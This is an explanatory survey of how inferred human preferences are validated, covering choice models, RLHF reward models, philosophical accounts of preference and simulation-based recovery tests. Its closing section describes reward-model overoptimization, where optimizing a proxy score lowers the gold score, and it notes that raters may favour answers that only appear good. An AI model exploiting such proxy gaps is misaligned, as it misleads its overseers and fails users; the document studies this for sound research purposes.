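# What counts as ground truth when evaluating inferred human preferences

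## What an inferred preference is and how it can be checked

An inferred preference is an estimate of what a person wants, based on their choices, ratings, words or behaviour. The method that produces the estimate, called a preference learning method, can be a statistical formula with a few parameters or a neural network with billions. Economists use these methods to model what consumers will buy, cognitive scientists use them to explain how people work out one another's tastes, and AI developers use them to train chatbots to give answers that users like.

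To judge how good these methods' estimates are, the people who build or rely on them need a validation target, which is the data or judgement they score the estimates against. Nobody can observe a preference directly, as a forecaster can observe the next day's weather, and scholars dispute whether a single true preference even exists. Researchers therefore use substitutes, chiefly later choices, people's own reports, what people approve of on reflection, and other people's opinions. These can disagree, so "the method is 80% accurate" means little unless the reader knows which substitute the researchers used.

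### Preference, utility and choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Both adjectives matter for testing. A preference is subjective because it belongs to a person, so claiming that a certain viewer prefers documentaries to thrillers is different from claiming that documentaries are better. It is comparative because it always ranks one thing against another, so someone can like thrillers and still like nearly everything else more.

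Utility is a number assigned to each option so that the preferred option gets the higher number. The word once meant an amount of pleasure, but in modern use the number only represents the preference. In the simplest version only the order matters, so utilities of 3 and 1 describe the same preference as 300 and 2. This version still requires that the person can compare every pair of options (completeness) and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). The encyclopedia gives cases in which real people plausibly fail each condition. Measuring how much more a person prefers one option to another requires stronger assumptions. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, did this by considering how people would choose between lotteries over the outcomes.

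A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice and dropping mental states altogether. Most economists did not go that far, but inferring preferences from choices, known as revealed preference, became standard practice. The inference can go wrong in ordinary situations. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Erna, a dinner guest, turns down the last apple out of politeness, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw only the refusal would conclude that she prefers no dessert to an apple.

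### Working backwards from choices

To get from choices to values, a researcher needs a choice model: a formula giving the probability of each choice from the values a person places on the options. The commonest one for two options is the logistic model,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))),

where u_A and u_B are the utilities of the options and exp is the exponential function. Economists call it the binary logit. In machine learning it usually goes by the name of Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952.

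An invented film-watcher, Nora, gets a utility of 1.0 from a thriller and 0.2 from a documentary. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that she will pick the thriller with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or on about 69 evenings out of 100. With equal utilities the probability would be 0.50, and with a gap of 3 it would be about 0.95. Adding 100 to both utilities would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap. An observer who doesn't know Nora's utilities but counts 69 thrillers in 100 evenings can invert the formula to recover a gap of ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80. But the observer cannot tell from the count alone whether she has a mild preference and chooses carefully or a strong one and chooses carelessly.

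*Logit* (Train, 2003) splits utility into a part that the researcher can model and a part that the researcher does not know and treats as random. If the unknown part follows the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is the logistic formula. Daniel McFadden proved the converse in 1974. So a prediction of 0.69 may reflect everything the researcher failed to record, such as how tired Nora was, rather than indecision on her part.

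With more than two options, the probability of choosing an option is exp of its utility divided by the sum of exp of each option's utility. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, combine this formula with Bayes's rule, which starts from prior beliefs about a person's utilities and gives more weight to those that made the observed choice likely. Two choices from their experiments illustrate the rule. One person chooses a single piece of candy X over single pieces of four other candies. Another chooses a bundle of X and three other candies over a single piece.

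A choice is evidence about a preference only to the extent that people with different preferences would have chosen differently. Suppose that candy X has a utility of either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and that every other candy has a utility of 1. A person picking one of five candies would choose X with probability 0.20 if its utility is 1 and 0.65 if it is 3, so seeing them choose X raises the probability that its utility is 3 from 50% to about 76%. But almost anyone would take four candies, including X, over a single other candy. The probability of that choice is 0.95 if X has a utility of 1 and 0.99 if it has a utility of 3, so seeing it raises the 50% only to 51%.

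Real options differ in far more ways than candies do, which makes preferences harder to infer. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A human observer attributes the choice to Brown's small classes and ignores that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard logistic model fitted to thousands of features has no such way to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, and many different sets of utilities will fit the same few choices. This is a practical reason to check an inferred preference against something other than the data it was inferred from.

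### Reward models

A reward model is trained on human comparisons to score outputs. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human judgements on pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer. Its training penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability it gives to the human's choice, calculated by applying the logistic function to the chosen answer's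 score minus the other's. If two answers score 1.0 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.37 if the human chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.17 if the human chose the other. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards the human's order.

Reward modeling uses the economists' choice model with a neural network in place of the utility function, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. It therefore has the same limits. The scores are relative, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, not correct. Most reward models are also pooled, meaning they are fitted to everyone's comparisons together. When raters disagree, the single score depends on how the developers sampled the raters and combined their comparisons, and it may not match any one rater's preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep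 learning theory, accordingly treats the logistic formula as a local approximation and the reward model as a proxy.

### Four validation targets

Suppose a method infers the utilities above from Nora's viewing history, so it predicts the thriller whenever a thriller is paired with a documentary. A researcher now tests it on ten new pairs.

The first check uses held-out choices, which are real choices that the researcher kept from the method and uses only for the test. Nora watched the thriller on eight of ten evenings. The second check is self-report, which is what a person says she wants rather than what she chooses. Before those evenings, the researcher asked Nora which film in each pair she wanted to see, and she named the thriller for only three pairs. The third check is reflective endorsement, a person's approval of her choice after a chance to reconsider. A week later, the researcher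 asked Nora which film she would pick if she could have each evening back. She regretted three of the eight thrillers and neither of the documentaries, so she endorsed five of the thrillers. The fourth check is third-party judgement, a verdict from somebody else. Nora's friend, who heard about the documentaries but seldom about the thrillers, thought Nora would prefer the documentary in nine of the ten pairs.

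| Validation target | Method that predicts thrillers | Rival that predicts documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Self-report | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Reflective endorsement | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Third-party judgement | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The same inferred preference gets four scores, all calculated correctly. The ranking of the two methods also changes. The thriller method is better for a streaming service that wants to predict tonight's viewing, while its rival is better for building the watch list that Nora asks for.

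Nora is invented, but real customers also differ in what they plan to watch and what they choose on the night. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, followed 4,474 customers of an Australian DVD rental company through 101,545 rentals. Customers queued films in advance, then decided at home which disc to watch first. They kept highbrow films, such as documentaries, significantly longer than lowbrow ones, such as action films. When a customer had rented the more highbrow of two successive films first, the chance of returning the pair in reverse order rose by only 1.3%, from a baseline of 12%. The queue and the order of return both reflect real choices, so anyone testing an inferred preference against held-out choices still has to decide which choices to hold out.

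### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a validation target gives the same result when measured again under the same conditions. In Nora's case, it depends on whether she would give the same answer if shown the same pair again. The logistic model implies that she often would not. If she has a 0.69 chance of choosing the thriller each time and no memory of her earlier answer, she would give the same answer twice only 57% of the time.

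People's judgements of AI answers can also be inconsistent over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare pairs of AI answers and repeat the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When they had first rated an answer only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, and the paper excluded such cases when testing models. The sample is small, but the problem is general, because no method can perfectly predict answers that people do not repeat. The best attainable score, called the reliability ceiling, is not simply the repeat rate, so testers have to estimate it separately.

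A target is valid if it measures what the tester claims it measures, and a consistent target can still be invalid. Nora's friend might give the same ten verdicts every week and still be wrong about her. Nora's choices might be perfectly regular because her flatmate holds the remote control, in which case they may not show what she prefers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a corresponding case in AI training, in which one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both raters can be entirely consistent, but a developer who mistakes their disagreement for a difference in values will personalise the system instead of clarifying the question.

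More data helps with random inconsistency, because errors in both directions average out, but it doesn't correct for a misread question. Inconsistency also isn't always random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from existing datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been pure noise, removing those raters would have left the averages roughly unchanged. The result does not prove that the remaining raters were right, because people who answer erratically may also hold different views, which are lost when their ratings are removed.

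The choice of measure can also determine whether two targets seem to agree. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and then rated AI answers. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but did not favour answers that scored higher on a text measure designed to represent the same quality. A researcher using only the text measure might have concluded that people don't know what they value.

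### What each discipline usually checks against

Economists mostly test a choice model on choices, preferably ones that weren't used to fit it. Cognitive scientists often study how observers infer other people's preferences, so they test a model against those inferences instead. Jern and colleagues had participants rank 47 choices by hypothetical people according to how strongly each suggested a liking for one item, then evaluated the model by how well its ranking matched the participants'. Since the choosers were hypothetical, there were no actual tastes to recover. A close match is evidence that people reason about each other in the way the model describes, but it doesn't show whether such reasoning identifies anyone's preferences correctly.

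Builders of reward models usually report accuracy on pairs of answers held back from training. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), for instance, scores its reward models on a test set of paired responses to counselling clients and on RewardBench, a widely used general benchmark. Some developers also judge the reward model by the AI system it helps to train, which is called downstream evaluation. Like the economists' held-out choices, held-back pairs record the choices of the person who made the comparison. But that person is often a paid rater working to instructions, whose choice is a third-party judgement for the user who will eventually read the chatbot's answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that time pressure and cultural context affect raters' judgements, and that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

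## Why there is no agreed true preference to check against

When a developer says that a method has learned what its users want, the claim can mean at least four things: that the inferred preference predicts what users do, that it describes something in their minds, that satisfying it would be good for them, or that it would make a good objective for training an AI system. Evidence for one of these meanings can be irrelevant to another, so a tester has to decide which one to test before choosing a validation target.

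### Four claims and the targets that bear on them

Held-out choices directly test whether a method predicts what people will choose, provided those choices come from the circumstances in which someone will use the predictions. Sometimes the user needs only predictions. A tobacco company, for example, can forecast how many packets a smoker will buy without considering why she smokes or whether she is trying to stop.

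The claim about minds needs a stricter test. If an inferred preference describes a cause of the smoker's choices, it should still predict them when her surroundings change, for instance when she moves to a town with fewer shops. Held-out choices from the new town are therefore better evidence than another month of purchases in the old one. Self-report is also relevant evidence, since people have some access to their own minds.

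Choices are evidence about welfare only if people choose what is good for them, and a smoker may herself say that she doesn't. What she endorses on reflection is better evidence. So is the judgement of someone who knows the consequences better than she does, as her doctor might.

The training claim mostly concerns reward models. A reward model can match the raters' choices on every pair in a test set and still be a poor objective, because training may produce answers unlike any the raters compared. Downstream evaluation addresses this problem, but somebody then has to judge the trained system against one of the other targets.

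Economists, psychologists and philosophers also disagree about what a preference is, and on some of their views at least one of these claims makes little sense.

### Preference as a summary of choice

Paul Samuelson proposed doing without mental states because he thought utility could not be measured and wanted to derive economists' laws of consumer demand from observable choices alone (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950 by adding a stronger consistency condition on choices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases, so a programme intended to remove utility from economics produced a way to calculate it.

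Beck separates this programme from two claims often made alongside it. The first is that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the second is that a preference, in economics, is only a pattern in choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whom Hausman (2011) quotes in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, wrote that in the standard approach the terms "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. If they are right, validation is simple, because a held-out choice is part of the preference itself and what people say or later regret is irrelevant.

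Critics answer that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. An observer who infers that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably mispredict her next meal. Critics also point out that economists use preferences to explain choices. If the preference is just the choice, then "she ordered the vegetarian dish because she preferred it" means only that she ordered it because she ordered it.

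Thoma nevertheless defends the view. She argues that economists who treat the mind as a black box avoid relying on psychological theories that may be false, and that their models apply however people reach their decisions. Beck replies that a mental-state view can offer the same advantages if it defines a preference by what it does, whatever process in the brain does it. Sam's mistake matters more to a tester because it spoils predictions as well as explanations. Even someone who cares only about predicting held-out choices has to know what people thought they were choosing.

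### Preference as a state of mind

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that economists already treat preferences as mental states, even if some of them describe their work differently. On his account, preferences are subjective and determine choices only together with beliefs. To prefer one option is to rank it higher after considering everything one thinks is relevant to its value, including manners and duty as well as enjoyment. Erna, the dinner guest who politely left the last apple, did prefer to leave it, all things considered, so her refusal hid her liking for apples but not her preference.

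On this view, preferences are in the mind, so verbal reports and findings from psychology or neuroscience can also help to identify them. But the preferences to be identified are then very detailed. Thoma describes someone who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both days into one consistent ranking, a modeller has to list "tea before an important meeting" as a separate option. Thoma doubts that the desires of everyday psychology correspond to rankings of such finely described options. Beck thinks her argument relies on mistaken assumptions about how to identify mental states, but a method that records only "coffee" and "tea" will still wrongly treat the drinker's choices as inconsistent.

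Hausman also denies that satisfying a preference is the same as being well off. People form preferences based on false beliefs, and sometimes they knowingly act against their own interests. He regards preferences as usually good evidence about welfare. So even if a method recovered someone's preference ranking perfectly and matched every available target, it might still not show what would be good for her.

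### Preferences that people construct when asked

A mental-state view is harder to defend if people have no ranking in mind until somebody asks for one. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments that suggest this is the case. In one, Slovic and fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein offered pairs of bets to gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. One bet in a typical pair gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning $3 and a 1 in 12 chance of losing $6. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning $19.75 and a 10 in 12 chance of losing $1.25. Both bets are worth $2.25 on average.

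The gamblers first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but they set a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. A method fitted to these people's choices would do badly if scored against their prices, and vice versa.

The reversal runs too heavily in one direction for random inconsistency to explain it. Slovic proposes that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas people choosing give more weight to the probabilities. In a later experiment designed to find the cause, 40% to 50% of responses showed the reversal. Only 10% of those reversals came from preferences that ran in a circle. The rest arose because people gave different answers about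 the same bets when choosing and when pricing.

The gap between preferences measured in different ways can be even larger. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the programme that saved more lives.

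Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference on the spot, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. With Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, he compared designers of surveys on environmental values to architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. On this view, a method for inferring preferences may predict held-out answers well only because the held-out questions are the same kind as the ones it learned from.

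Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work, but still found reversals after correcting for them. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That result can be explained with or without stable preferences, since practice may have helped people find the preferences they already had, or the penalties may have taught them to be consistent.

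Slovic's claim is also limited to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and gambles. It gives little reason to doubt that a person who has bought the same coffee for ten years prefers it. Judging two long chatbot answers about an unfamiliar subject is probably more like pricing a gamble than buying the usual coffee, so evaluators have reason to repeat such comparisons with the question worded differently.

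### Welfare from a selected set of choices

Even if a person's choices conflict and there may be no ranking behind them, an economist can still look for what the choices have in common. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) treat choices as a guide to welfare without assuming that they reflect underlying preferences. They count one option as unambiguously better for a person than another if, roughly, she never chooses the second when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, their method leaves the options unranked.

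Whether two choices conflict depends on how we distinguish the options from the conditions of choice, such as the time of day or which option is the default. Suppose an office worker is choosing a snack for next Tuesday afternoon. She picks an apple if asked after lunch and a chocolate bar if asked late in the day, when she is hungrier. The available snacks and the time of eating are the same in both cases, so Bernheim and Rangel would treat the time of asking as a condition of choice and leave the two snacks unranked. If she picked the apple over a stale biscuit no matter when she was asked, the apple would rank higher than the biscuit.

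An analyst can get more rankings by narrowing the set of choices that count, which Bernheim and Rangel call the welfare-relevant domain. They propose leaving out suspect situations, in which a person misperceived her options because of a lapse of attention or memory, a wrong forecast or slow learning. A choice made in a suspect situation is a mistake if her choices in other situations contradict it. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. The analyst doesn't infer that they wanted to be hit, and counts only the choices they make when they have noticed the traffic.

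Evidence that a situation is suspect has to come from outside the choice itself, such as from a knowledge test, an eye examination or the person's own statement that she misread something. Testers cleaning held-out data can therefore drop choices made by people who failed a comprehension check, but not choices that merely look foolish. They should fix the criterion before seeing which choices the method gets wrong. Otherwise they can raise any method's score by attributing its errors to the users.

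The rule does not help when people understand their options and still choose differently at different times. Someone may choose to skip dessert when asked in the morning and then order it at dinner. One analyst will count the morning choice because temptation is absent, while another will count the dinner choice because she fully appreciates what the dessert is worth only then. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices alone cannot decide between these positions. Asking her which choice should count does not help either, because she has to answer in advance, which makes her answer another choice made at a distance from the dessert.

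### Sugden's objection to the rational self

Many economists want to work out what a person would choose if she made no errors of reasoning, which Hausman calls preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, enclosed in a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. Economists study the shell in detail but offer no psychological account of the agent inside.

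The main example is a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The two groups faced the same outcomes, so the difference looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He might be able to work out everything about the cake's effects on his health, but it's hard to see how he could work out how much he feels like eating it. If his desire still depended on where the cake was, removing every error would not have produced one stable preference.

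The objection does not apply to easy cases. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake. The objection is also weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who accept that some options will go unranked, than against anyone who promises a complete set of true preferences. In defense of purification, *The econ within or the econ above* argues that the idea needs only structural rationality, meaning coherence among a person's attitudes, and no hidden agent who reasons its way to them. This removes the dubious psychology but does not determine what the mug is worth to someone, since a person could be entirely coherent in valuing it at $3.12 or at $7.12. Theories that define true preference as what someone would want under ideal conditions, and experiments that let people revise their choices, try to settle such cases through reflection.

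### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data on a person's behaviour is enough, by itself, to settle what she prefers. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers a person's goals from her actions. They divide the explanation of her behaviour into a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, the decision process that turns those values into actions. The planner includes all her skill, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts.

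Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to prove this, because it fits every reward function. Someone who eats an apple every day might love apples and act sensibly, hate apples and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing at all and follow a routine. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation in the environment.

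"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" finds that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour makes it harder to identify her preferences. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Absurd explanations are among the shortest, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing all of a person's values, along with how she acts on them, adds almost nothing to the length, so "she loves apples" and "she hates apples and always acts against her wishes" are about equally simple. The paper argues informally that a sensible explanation has to be longer, because it must say how strong each bias is, in which situations and for whom. The results hold only for programming languages that are reasonable in a sense the paper defines.

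The rival explanations still predict the same choices, and held-out choices can confirm those predictions. But the explanations imply different ways of helping the person. An AI system that acted on the reversed values would optimize for what she least wants.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and how they go wrong, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. One such assumption, built into the logistic choice model, is that people are more likely to choose what they value more. This rules out the explanation that people consistently choose what they value least, but it also means the model treats every regular bias as part of what the person wants.

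### The bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes how a well-meaning host can misjudge a guest's preferences by watching what she eats. The guest finishes a bowl of potato chips at a party, so the host concludes that she likes them and refills the bowl. She finishes that too, and goes home wishing she had eaten less. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been the right thing to do.

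The model explains the guest's behaviour with two selves. An impulsive self reaches for the next chip whenever it appeals, and a reflective self decides only when the impulse is absent. In a feed of posts or videos, the reflective self still wants more after each item with probability q, and the impulsive self carries on regardless with probability p. On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items but consumes 1/(1 − p) times that many.

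If q is 0.9, she wants ten items. Each of those is worth 1.5 to her, and every item she consumes, wanted or not, takes time she could have spent on something worth 1. If p is 0.5, she consumes 11 items, for a net gain of 15 − 11 = 4. If the platform finds content that raises p to 0.8, she consumes 14 and her net gain falls to 1. Someone who measured her preferences by the length of her visits would record an improvement. At a p of 0.9, she would consume 19 items and lose 4, and since her reflective self can foresee this, she stays away.

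The same ambiguity appears in the logistic model. Suppose not eating has a value of 0. Model A assigns chips a value of 2, while Model B assigns them a value of −1 and adds an impulse of 3 when the bowl is in reach. When the bowl is in front of the guest, the total is 2 in both models, so both predict that she will eat with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. Without the impulse, Model A still predicts 0.88, but Model B predicts 1/(1 + exp(1)), or 0.27.

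Even thousands more held-out choices from the same party cannot distinguish the models, but choices made without the impulse can. Suppose that on ten occasions the host asks her the day before a party whether to put out chips for her. Model A predicts that she will say yes about nine times, and Model B about three. Moving the bowl across the room would be a poorer test, because if the walk were unpleasant enough to subtract 3 from the value of eating, both models would predict a 0.27 probability that she eats.

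Self-report could also separate the two models. Model A implies that she would like a refill and Model B that she wouldn't, but if she is asked while she is eating, her answer may reflect the impulse. Reflective endorsement is another test. The next morning she should be content under Model A and regretful under Model B, unless she would regret any large meal. Third-party judgement depends on what the third party knows about her. Another guest who has only watched her eat knows no more than the host, but her flatmate, whom she has asked to hide the chips at home, knows much more.

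Kleinberg and colleagues suggest similar checks for online platforms, including satisfaction surveys and enforced breaks. If many users leave as soon as a break interrupts them, impulse was probably keeping them there. A platform can also track whether fewer people visit while those who do stay longer. But they warn that such conclusions depend on the designer's sense of how a break or feature affects people, and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

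In a third model, Model C, chips have a value of 2, as in Model A, but people underrate them by 3 when the bowl is out of reach because they forget how good chips taste.

| Model | Value of chips | Effect of the situation | Eats when the bowl is in reach | Accepts chips in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | −1 | impulse adds 3 in reach | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | distance subtracts 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

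Models B and C predict the same choices both in advance and at the party, so no number of these choices can separate them. Yet a kind host would take the bowl away if Model B is right and refill it if Model C is right. What the guest says the day before or the morning after won't decide between them either, because a defender of Model C will reply that the guest is again judging chips from a distance. Kleinberg and colleagues settle the question by assuming that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Most people would probably agree with them about chips, but might hesitate over a guest who plans to leave early every time, stays until the end, and is annoyed with herself in the morning for having enjoyed it.

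## Testing where the preference is known in advance

Researchers can avoid the dispute over true preferences by supplying the preference themselves. They can program it into a simulated person, pay a volunteer for choices that satisfy it, or teach it to someone as the rules of a game. They then give the inference method only the resulting choices and compare the preference it infers with the one they supplied.

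### Parameter recovery

Cognitive scientists call the basic version of this test parameter recovery. A parameter is a number in a model that can differ between people, such as the weight someone gives to price. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes the procedure. The researcher picks parameter values, uses the model to generate artificial choices, fits the same model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the original values. Over many repetitions, the estimates should closely match the original values and not be consistently too high or too low. If they don't, either the code has a bug or the experiment provides too little information.

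One example is a game with two slot machines, where one pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. A simulated player doesn't know the odds and learns them over 1,000 plays. Two parameters control the player's behavior. The learning rate sets how far each result shifts the player's estimate of a machine's value, and the other parameter sets how consistently the player picks the machine that seems better. Across 1,000 simulated players, fitting the model to their choices recovered both parameters fairly well, but the estimates of both were more accurate when the true consistency value was between 1 and 10. Players with much higher values nearly always pick the better machine, so their choices look alike.

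Successfully recovering known preferences shows that a method works only for the range of values the researcher tried, so that range should match real people's. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, which concerns choices between rewards at different times, drew 100 combinations of parameters from models fitted to real participants and simulated the same experiment 100 times with each combination.

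Recovery can also succeed for one parameter and fail for another. In the preference task examined in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, the fit recovered the average value that simulated people placed on items, but not how much the values varied from item to item. Removing the noise from the simulated choices further improved recovery of the averages, but recovery of the variation remained only modest. More data would probably help recover the averages, but recovering the variation requires a simpler model or a different task.

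A related test, model recovery, checks whether a researcher can tell which of several models produced the choices. Wilson and Collins simulated players using five models, including one that pressed buttons at random. In the noisier of their two simulations, the fitting procedure identified every random player. But when the random model fit best, a random player had produced the data only 54% of the time, assuming all five kinds of player were equally common, because noisy versions of the other models can also look random. So a report that a choice model "fits best" means little without an estimate of how often such a result is correct.

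### A simulated person who breaks the assumptions

Wilson and Collins describe successful recovery as a best-case scenario, because the researcher fits the choices with the same model that generated them. Real people almost certainly choose in a more complicated way. To see how much this could matter, a tester can simulate a person whose choices don't follow the model.

Suppose a simulated film-watcher gives a weight of 1 to each star in a film's reviews, but doesn't look at the reviews on half of her evenings. If two films differ only by one star, she picks the better-reviewed one with probability 0.731 when she looks and 0.5 when she doesn't. Overall, she picks it with probability 0.616. A logistic model fitted on the assumption that she always looks gives a weight of ln(0.616/0.384), or about 0.47. Watching her for more evenings makes this estimate more precise but doesn't move it towards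 the true weight of 1.

Now suppose she always notices the rental price, and each dollar off also has a weight of 1. A star is then worth a dollar to her, but the fitted estimate is 47 cents. If a film with one more star costs 70 cents extra, her own weights favour paying. The fit predicts that she will pay on 44% of evenings, and she actually pays on 45%, because half the time she notices the higher price but not the extra star. Held-out choices like these would support the estimate, even though it is about half the true value.

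Pairs with a larger difference in reviews would expose the problem. For a three-star difference at the same price, a weight of 0.47 predicts she will choose the better-reviewed film 80% of the time, but she does so only 73% of the time. If researchers suspect inattention, they can add a parameter for how often she looks and estimate it from the one-star and three-star pairs together. Wilson and Collins tested this kind of correction on simulated players who favoured the left-hand slot machine. Fitting a model without this bias gave poor estimates of learning rate and consistency, and adding it made both much more accurate.

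Passing a recovery test shows that a method works if people behave as it assumes, and that the experiment collects enough information to use the method. It can't show that people behave that way. Failure is more decisive, since a method that cannot recover a preference from ideal data is unlikely to recover one from real choices.

### Simulated labellers and gold reward models

AI researchers run a similar test by programming a simulated labeller with a fixed reward function and having it compare an AI agent's actions. If they instead ask a language model to play a particular real person, they need that person's own answers as a check.

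Even a fixed reward function does not determine which comparisons a labeller should make. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent crossing a 49-square grid. It lost 1 point per step, gained 200 at the goal and lost 200 if it fell off a cliff. The researchers kept these rewards fixed and varied how often the labeller expected the agent to move at random. This expectation matters because a short route along a cliff is a good choice only for an agent that can stay on it. When the agent never moved at random, it scored 7.9 on average if its labeller knew this and 3.5 if its labeller expected random moves half the time. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.4 if its labeller expected this and −8.5 if its labeller expected none. But when 10% of its moves were random, a labeller who expected none produced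 a better agent than one who expected the correct rate.

Real people's comparisons also depend on such beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of it crashing, then asked them to compare pairs of driving clips. Among the 138 participants in the final analysis, those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more. The difference was small but statistically significant, though neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Since nobody knew these participants' reward functions, the study can't show which group's answers better reflected what its members wanted.

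Nobody can write down a scoring rule for good chatbot answers the way they can for a grid. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels, then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score while tracking the gold score. In one version, best-of-n, they generated n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest.

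The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the original language model and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the range of answers has moved from the original model's. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. More training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

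Measuring these curves with human raters would have been very expensive. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using a gold model instead leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Raters may, for instance, choose answers that only appear to do what they want. The researchers also warn that reward models' scores may be correlated with one another, so a proxy may match a gold model more easily than it would match a person.

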